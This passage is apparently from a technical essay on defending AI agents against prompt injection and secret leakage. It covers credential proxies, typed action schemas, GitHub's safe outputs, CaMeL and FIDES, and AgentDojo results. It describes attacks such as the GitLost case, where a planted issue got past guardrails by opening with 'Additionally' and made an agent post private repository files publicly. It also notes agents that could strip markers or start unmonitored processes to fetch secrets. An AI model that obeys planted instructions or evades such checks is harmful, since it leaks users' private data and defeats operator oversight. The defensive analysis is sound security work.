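Kenney and colleagues also recommend separate identities for reading and writing. An agent can then investigate a problem with a read-only token, and the operator can reserve the write token for publishing the result. But giving the agent both placeholders at the start would remove most of the benefit, because an attacker could plant text that gets the agent to use the write placeholder. The proxy should withhold the write token until a person or a fixed rule has approved the step that needs it.

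Daytona, like Vercel, lets an operator change the credentials of a running sandbox, and the change affects outgoing requests within seconds. Docker can supply a credential during installation and stop inserting it before the agent starts. However, Docker can still insert credentials into requests to that credential's domain if any credential for the running agent also covers the domain.

Permissions that create new credentials need particular attention. On Amazon's cloud, for example, an identity with the right permission can create an access key, and the reply includes the new secret. The proxy has no record of that secret, so it can't search the reply for it, and the agent receives a key it can read. Adding an attacker's login key to an account also gives the attacker access, without returning any secret.

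#### Short lifetimes and limits on use

Short-lived tokens reduce the damage from a leak. A token that expires in an hour is of little use to someone who finds it in a log the next day. But a short expiry doesn't prevent misuse during the session, because the proxy will keep supplying valid tokens.

Expiry matters most when cancelling a token is slow. According to StartIT, Discord gave bot developers no programmatic way to reset a token, even after a confirmed leak, and directed them to its support team. An operator who leaked thousands of long-lived tokens would have to rely on that manual process while an attacker could still use them.

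Expiry also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Docker forwards access to the user's SSH keys by default, where they are available, although its newer add-on packages must request it. A misdirected agent could use that access to sign an attacker's code changes as the user, and the signature would remain after the sandbox was gone.

The proxy can limit how much an agent does with a key. Maiti's proxy for healthcare agents limits the rate and size of requests, and dvergr proposes a daily quota for each secret. Quotas are a good defence against an agent that runs up a large bill on a model API, but a poor one against destructive actions, since deleting a repository takes one small request. For such actions, dvergr suggests human approval.

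*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes giving the agent narrowly defined actions instead of general use of a key. A trusted program holds the secret and carries out only web requests that fit a fixed format, or particular SSH actions. The paper describes a working prototype and a plan for testing it against prompt injection and tool misuse. The approach would limit what an agent can do even if the service offers only tokens with broad permissions.

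### Data that has no placeholder

Placeholders can't replace source code, contracts or customer records, because the agent has to read them. It can therefore send them to any host the network rules allow.

varlock's default mode, like fnox's permissive one, lets through traffic to hosts that have no rule. To keep an agent from uploading a customer list to an attacker's server, the operator has to turn on strict mode and prevent programs from bypassing the proxy.

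Even in strict mode, data can leave through the approved hosts. Ghosh states that Tracekit Box controls which hosts an agent may contact, not what it sends them. Its preset for the Go programming language, for instance, allows a package service that fetches material from other sites, and Ghosh warns that this service could relay files from the agent's workspace. In the Cowork case, too, the attacker supplied their own key and didn't need the user's.

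An attacker can use a protected key to reach more data. A misdirected agent might use a placeholder to download records from a company's customer database and then post them to another approved host. The proxy would insert the database key without revealing it, but the records would still leak. Limiting the database identity to the few records a task needs reduces this loss more than any improvement in how the proxy handles the key.

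An operator could use placeholders for some ordinary data, such as account numbers that the agent only has to copy from one form to another.

### Reaching the secret at its source

Everything so far assumes that the agent can't access the proxy or its secret store. That is often untrue on a developer's own computer, where the agent and the proxy may run under the same user account. Operating systems grant many permissions by account, so the agent can often read whatever the proxy can.

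With fnox, a program running as the user can retrieve a secret by running `fnox get`. varlock has checks meant to stop an agent from doing this, but it comes with a warning that a determined agent can start a process that the proxy doesn't monitor and fetch secrets directly from their source.

An agent could also loosen the rules on where a secret may be sent. varlock blocks configuration reloads requested by an agent, but it detects the agent by markers that the agent can remove. An agent could edit the configuration, remove those markers and then get varlock to load the new rules.

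Even without isolation, these proxies keep keys out of printed environment variables, error reports and the model's context, where an agent might expose them by mistake. To stop a hostile agent, the operator also has to isolate it from the secret store, as fnox advises.

A shared folder can let an agent that holds only placeholders run code on the host, outside its sandbox. Docker can obtain a secret by running a command on the host, such as a script that asks a password manager for it. If the script is in a folder that the sandbox can write to, the agent can rewrite it, and Docker will run the agent's version. Docker therefore tells users to keep such scripts, and any files they load, outside those folders.

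The store may also be an ordinary file. On Linux machines without a running keychain service, Docker saves secrets in the user's configuration folder and protects them only with file permissions. A user who shares their whole home folder with the sandbox could therefore give the agent the keys the placeholders were meant to hide.

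## Fixed action schemas in place of shell commands

An agent that holds only placeholder credentials can still write its own requests, including harmful ones if it is misdirected. An operator can stop the agent from writing its own requests by replacing the shell with an action schema, a fixed set of actions with typed fields. Each field accepts one kind of value, such as a number, a choice from a list or text of limited length. The harness checks each action against the schema before carrying it out.

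A fixed action schema lets the operator write the destination into the code that carries out the action, whereas the destination of a shell command may become clear only once the command is running. For example, a model that calls `create_issue` to file a bug report supplies a title and a description. The call has no field for a server, so planted text can't change where the report is sent.

The type of a field also limits how much data it can carry. A field with *n* possible values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits per call. A choice among 16 labels carries at most four bits, so leaking a 256-bit key through it would take 64 calls. A free-text field can carry far more. The description in GitHub's `create_issue` action can have up to 65,000 characters, enough for a whole source file.

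### One bug fix, done two ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a crash in a parser and open a pull request. With a shell, the agent edits the file, runs the tests and finishes with commands like these:

```
git checkout -b fix-parser
git commit -am "Fix crash on empty input"
git push origin fix-parser
gh pr create --title "Fix parser" --body "Handles empty input"
```

The model writes every word of these commands, so text planted in a bug report could make it push to a different server, open the pull request on a stranger's project, or run a fifth command that uploads a file. *GitInject* (2026) reports that such an agent in an automated build system often has a token for the repository, permission to post comments and a shell on the machine that runs the job. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts against workflows of this kind in public repositories. Some attackers hid instructions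 in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but the model reads.

With typed actions, the agent still edits files and commits changes on its own machine, but it can't push them. Instead, it calls `create_pull_request`, and a separate program applies the change. The table is based on the version in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*.

| Field | Who sets it | What an attacker could do with it |
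|---|---|---|
| Repository | The operator, who can let the agent choose from a list | Send the change to another listed repository |
| Base branch | The operator, who can let the agent choose from a list | Aim the change at another listed branch |
| Draft status, labels, reviewers | The operator | Nothing |
| Branch name | The agent; GitHub replaces invalid characters and adds a random suffix | Carry a short secret |
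| Title | The agent, after any prefix the operator sets | Carry a short secret or mislead the reviewer |
| Description | The agent; GitHub cleans the text | Carry private text |
| Patch (the changes to the code) | The agent, up to 100 files and 1,024 KB by default | Carry copies of files, or malicious code |

The attacker can no longer choose the server or invent a new kind of request, but the patch alone can hold a megabyte of stolen files. Only colleagues with access can read those files if the repository is private, but anyone can if it is public.

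The schema also can't distinguish a bug fix from a back door. GitHub therefore refuses, by default, any patch that changes package manifests, agents' instruction files, security settings or a top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. These files can alter what other programs install or run. Pull requests created this way don't start the project's automated tests by default, so malicious code in the patch doesn't run immediately.

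### How much freedom a schema leaves

Schemas differ in how much they restrict the model, and the loosest have a free URL field. A web-fetch tool whose only field is the address can't run programs or delete files, but like Claude Code's WebFetch, it can send out a secret in the address, just as curl would. The harness can check the address against an allowlist, but data can still leak through the allowed sites. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a tool that only searches the public web may have effects that outsiders can observe, such as an entry in a site's visitor statistics.

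A narrower schema lets the model choose a connector from a list, as in the vault that Kenney and colleagues tested. They note that the vault limits what a call can authenticate to, not which calls the agent makes. The code in their experiment could reach echo services that had no connector, so the list controlled where the key went but not where data did. To control both, the operator has to close every other route to the network. The connector should also specify the account, or the agent could supply an attacker's key for the same host.

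The harness can also take the recipient from the user's request or from the event that started the job. For example, an agent that answers a bug report can be limited to commenting on that report. The attacker then can't redirect the message but can still influence its text. If the attacker can read what the recipient receives, as anyone can with a public comment, fixing the recipient doesn't help. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that approving the destination is enough, and notes that a check can use only the information available where it runs. A check based only on the recipient's name can't detect whether the message contains a private file.

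The strictest schema has no outgoing actions. The agent reads, then answers the user, and the harness displays the answer without loading images, since an image's address can carry data out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design, the action selector. A customer service agent might choose between sending a link to the customer's last order and pointing the customer to the password settings. The results of these actions never return to the model, so text planted in an order record can't affect the model's next action.

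### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents on GitHub's automation service, uses typed actions for everything an agent changes on GitHub. GitHub calls them safe outputs. The agent proposes changes, and a separate job with write permission makes them. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The agent runs with a token that can only read. To comment on a bug report, it calls `add_comment` with the text.
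2. A gateway program checks the call's structure and adds it to a file of proposed operations. Nothing has changed on GitHub yet.
3. GitHub's automation service stores the file and passes it to the second job, which the agent can't access.
4. The second job checks the limits and targets, cleans the text and makes the change with its own write credentials.

An attacker who takes over the agent through an injection therefore gains read access and the ability to make proposals. Because the proposals are data, not commands, the second job can inspect all of them before acting on any. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes three fixed-rule checks at this stage: whether the operator has allowed that kind of change, whether the agent has exceeded its limit on the number of changes, and whether the text contains unwanted material such as secrets or web addresses.

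According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent can by default post only one comment per run, and only on the item that started the workflow. The second job ignores any other item number the agent supplies unless the operator has set the target to "any". Operators can also use a staged mode to preview changes without making them.

A field that takes a file path needs special care, because the program that opens the file may have more access than the agent. GitHub lets an agent attach a file to a bug report by giving its path. A program without special privileges reads the file and puts the contents in the proposal, so the job with write access never opens a path the agent chose. This program accepts only files in the project folder and one temporary folder. It also refuses symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, and common credential locations such as `.ssh`.

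GitHub acknowledges that the agent may still write plausible but inappropriate text within the limits. In July 2026 the security company Noma showed how serious this could be with an attack it named GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow that Noma attacked. When someone assigned a bug report, the workflow read the report's title and text and replied with `add_comment`. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

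The attacker only had to post one crafted report in a public repository, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The agent followed the report's instructions, read a file it should have kept private and published the contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Noma got past them by introducing the request with the word "Additionally".

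The schema worked as intended in this attack. The agent used a permitted action to answer the report it was supposed to answer, and the private text left through the comment field. Private text had leaked the same way a year earlier in the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, where the agent had no shell, only typed GitHub tools. Filters for secrets and web addresses don't catch private text that is ordinary prose or code.

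Giving agents only the permissions they strictly need, as Noma advises, is more reliable than improving their guardrails. An agent that answers strangers in public seldom needs to read private repositories, and without that access it has no private data to leak in its comments.

### Choosing the actions before reading untrusted text

An operator can't always separate public from private, because an assistant with access to a mailbox sees both strangers' text and private data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose designs for such cases based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

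In the plan-then-execute design, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The model plans two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to send an email to `john.doe@company.com`, with the body left blank. The harness then runs the plan. A stranger's invitation may have planted text in its description, but by the time the model reads it, the harness will accept only the email to John Doe.

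Planted text can't change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the message, perhaps by inventing a meeting or adding a link to a malicious site. It can't add private emails to the message, because the plan never reads the mailbox. If the user had also asked for a summary of the day's emails, the model would have them in its context, and planted text could influence which details went to John Doe.

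In the dual-model design, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Willison, a privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$VAR$`. The privileged model can pass `$VAR$` to a tool without reading its contents, and the software fills in the value when it makes the call.

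For simple questions, the software can also restrict the quarantined model's answer. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and can answer only yes or no. A malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it can't make the assistant send a different file.

Hidden values create another problem. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find a supplier's address in an email thread and send the supplier a contract. The quarantined model finds an address, and the privileged model emails the contract to `$VAR$`. If the address came from an attacker's message in the thread, the contract goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model never read that message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a data-flow attack because the attacker changes a value inside a valid plan but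 not the plan itself.

### Deciding by origin and destination

Information-flow control addresses data-flow attacks by labelling every piece of data and checking the labels before each action. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source. A confidentiality label can record who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are the people who may read both. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then

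$$R(x \text{ combined with } y) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

A simple email policy could then require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be permitted to read everything in the message. The first condition would have stopped the contract from going to the attacker. The second would have stopped a GitLost workflow from posting private code in a public comment, because the public isn't permitted to read that code.

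CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, apply this idea to agents. Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES at Microsoft, describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. In one of those emails, an attacker tells the agent to forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, a privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

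```
emails = search_email("Project X")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the progress", emails)
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. The quarantined model may follow instructions in the attacker's email, but it has no tools, and the program sends only one message, to the manager. Before sending it, the interpreter calls a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's policies as small Python functions that inspect a tool call and its values and return a decision with a reason. If one of the emails was confidential and the manager wasn't allowed to read it, the policy could block the summary.

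In FIDES, the model chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing the whole program in advance. The context has its own label. If the raw emails entered the context, the attacker's message would make it untrusted, and the policy would block consequential actions such as sending email to an outside address. FIDES therefore stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model asks a quarantined model for a summary, receives a second variable and passes it to the email tool. The context stays trusted, so the agent can still send the message to the manager.

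The difference matters when a task depends on what the emails contain. CaMeL's program has to provide for the possibilities in advance. FIDES can query the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and choose its next step based on that answer. It can also reveal a variable in full, but doing so limits what it may do afterwards.

Neither system guarantees that the summary is true. The attacker's email is among the emails about Project X, so it can lead the quarantined model to report that the project is finished when it isn't. The labels mark the text as coming from an untrusted source, and the harness could pass that warning on to the manager.

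### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat tools while exposed to planted text meant to misdirect them. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

FIDES stopped every injection attack in the benchmark when it had appropriate policies. Without policy checks, every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks, so hiding text from the model was not enough. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 model. A basic agent does badly under these policies because it can't take further consequential actions once it reads an untrusted email. With the policy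 checks turned off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent because of its extra machinery.

Newer tests found that CaMeL reduces task completion more than earlier tests had shown. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using a language model to rewrite attacks after each failure. The rewritten attacks got past defences that look for suspicious text. One such filter, PIGuard, blocked every attack in AgentDojo's fixed set on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

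ROPE, a successor from August 2026, appears to offer a better balance. It accepts a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it can trace the value to the user. Ma and colleagues report that ROPE reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, and that attacks succeeded in at most 11% of cases in each of their three task categories. Ma is also ROPE's lead author, so an independent test would be useful.

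Some of these systems score well partly because they block actions the user asked for. A user who writes "Please do all the tasks I have on my TODO list" leaves the choice of actions to a web page that an attacker may have edited. On requests like this, the fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o mini, compared with 43.3% to 63.9% on more precise requests. Progent and DRIFT, two other systems that restrict actions, often permitted only reading on these open-ended requests, which protects the user but leaves the tasks undone.

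The scores also depend on what counts as a successful attack. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that AgentDojo can count an attack as successful when the agent attempts the attacker's action, even if the policy then blocks it. This could explain some of the apparent failures of systems that block actions.

When a policy blocks an action, the system may ask the user to approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that FIDES needed 1.7 times less human approval than a basic agent with the same kind of policy checks, and completed a similar share of tasks. No attack succeeded in that test, but the test assumed that a person would stop any harmful action sent for approval. That assumption is optimistic given approval fatigue, though fewer requests should reduce the fatigue.

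### The case for the shell

Programming is much harder to fit into a schema than email. A coding agent has to run compilers, test suites, package managers and the project's own scripts. It often can't plan its actions in advance, because the next step depends on the last error message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only one of the six designs they describe, the dual-model design, to a software engineering agent. Wang and colleagues found that some defences that control actions refuse so early on complex tasks that the agent becomes unusable.

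An agent with a shell can use any program that has a command line, including new ones, but with a schema, someone has to write each action, decide its limits and update it when the service changes. GitHub's reference for safe outputs lists more than 50 types of action. Four of them let an agent create, update, comment on and label items in Jira, a system for tracking work. The agent can't assign an item to a person, change its priority or attach a file.

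Information-flow policies need the same kind of upkeep. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) compared defences on several benchmarks but left CaMeL and ROPE out of one. CaMeL's policies were specific to its original benchmark, and ROPE would have needed a new list of sensitive fields and new tracking of data origins for all 349 environments. A company that connects an agent to dozens of internal tools would face similar work.

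Policies can also miss combinations of actions. CaMeL's policies check each call separately. *CaMeLoT* tries to overcome this limit with rules about the order of events. For example, an operator might want to forbid an agent from posting publicly once it has opened a customer's file, even if the post seems unrelated.

Vardanyan, who runs a company that makes a browser agent, argues for specialised tools because he thinks prompt injection makes a general-purpose autonomous browser unsafe. He also thinks developers should enforce safety limits in code rather than leave them to the model's judgement. This seems right for an agent that does the same few office tasks every day, since the operator can write the schema once and use it thousands of times. It is less convincing for a programmer's agent, whose next task may need a tool nobody has thought of.

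### A shell without a network, beside typed actions

An operator can keep the shell and still control where data goes by giving the agent a free-form shell in a sandbox with no network, and a few typed actions for any data that has to leave the sandbox. This works because most commands that need a shell don't need a network. Compiling code, running most tests and searching files all happen on one machine.

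GitHub's product comes close to this arrangement. Its agent can run shell commands and commit changes with git inside a container. GitHub says coding work needs broad access to compilers, interpreters and scripts, so it lets the agent see most of the machine's programs but hides selected folders and makes the rest read-only. When the agent finishes, the harness exports its commits as a patch, and the job with write permission applies the patch and opens the pull request. In the specification, the agent has no network access, although an operator can open the firewall to chosen hosts.

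For the parser fix, an operator might have the harness copy the repository into the sandbox and install the project's packages before the agent starts. The agent would have an unrestricted shell, a channel to its model and three typed actions. It could request a package by name and version from an internal mirror, read a page from a stored copy of the documentation, and propose one pull request to the original repository.

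An attacker who takes over this agent through planted text can run any command in the sandbox, but connections to outside addresses will fail, even if the command assembles the address from variables and scripts. The attacker can also ruin the working copy, which the operator can replace. Data can leave only through the three actions or the agent's channel to the model, so the operator should bind that channel to one account. Package and page requests can only select existing items, and they go to servers whose logs the attacker can't read. The remaining way to send data out is through the fields of the pull request.

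The operator can then decide how to treat those fields based on who will read them. In a private repository, the readers already have access to the code, and a reviewer can reject a bad patch. In a public repository, either the sandbox should contain nothing that must stay private, or a person should read the whole proposal before the second job publishes it. Reading one finished proposal is easier than judging dozens of commands as they appear, though a reviewer could still overlook a key in a large patch.

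The arrangement has drawbacks. Tests that call a live service will fail, and an agent that discovers it needs another library has to ask for it. GitHub gives agents two actions for reporting a missing tool or missing data, and doesn't limit how many reports they can make. An operator can use these reports to decide which actions to add, but should read them with some suspicion, because planted text can also make an agent ask for more access.

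Each added action needs the same scrutiny as a new host on an allowlist. GitHub lets operators turn any public GitHub Action (a packaged step written by another developer) into a typed tool whose fields come from the Action's own definition. If one of those fields is a web address, the model can again choose where to send data.
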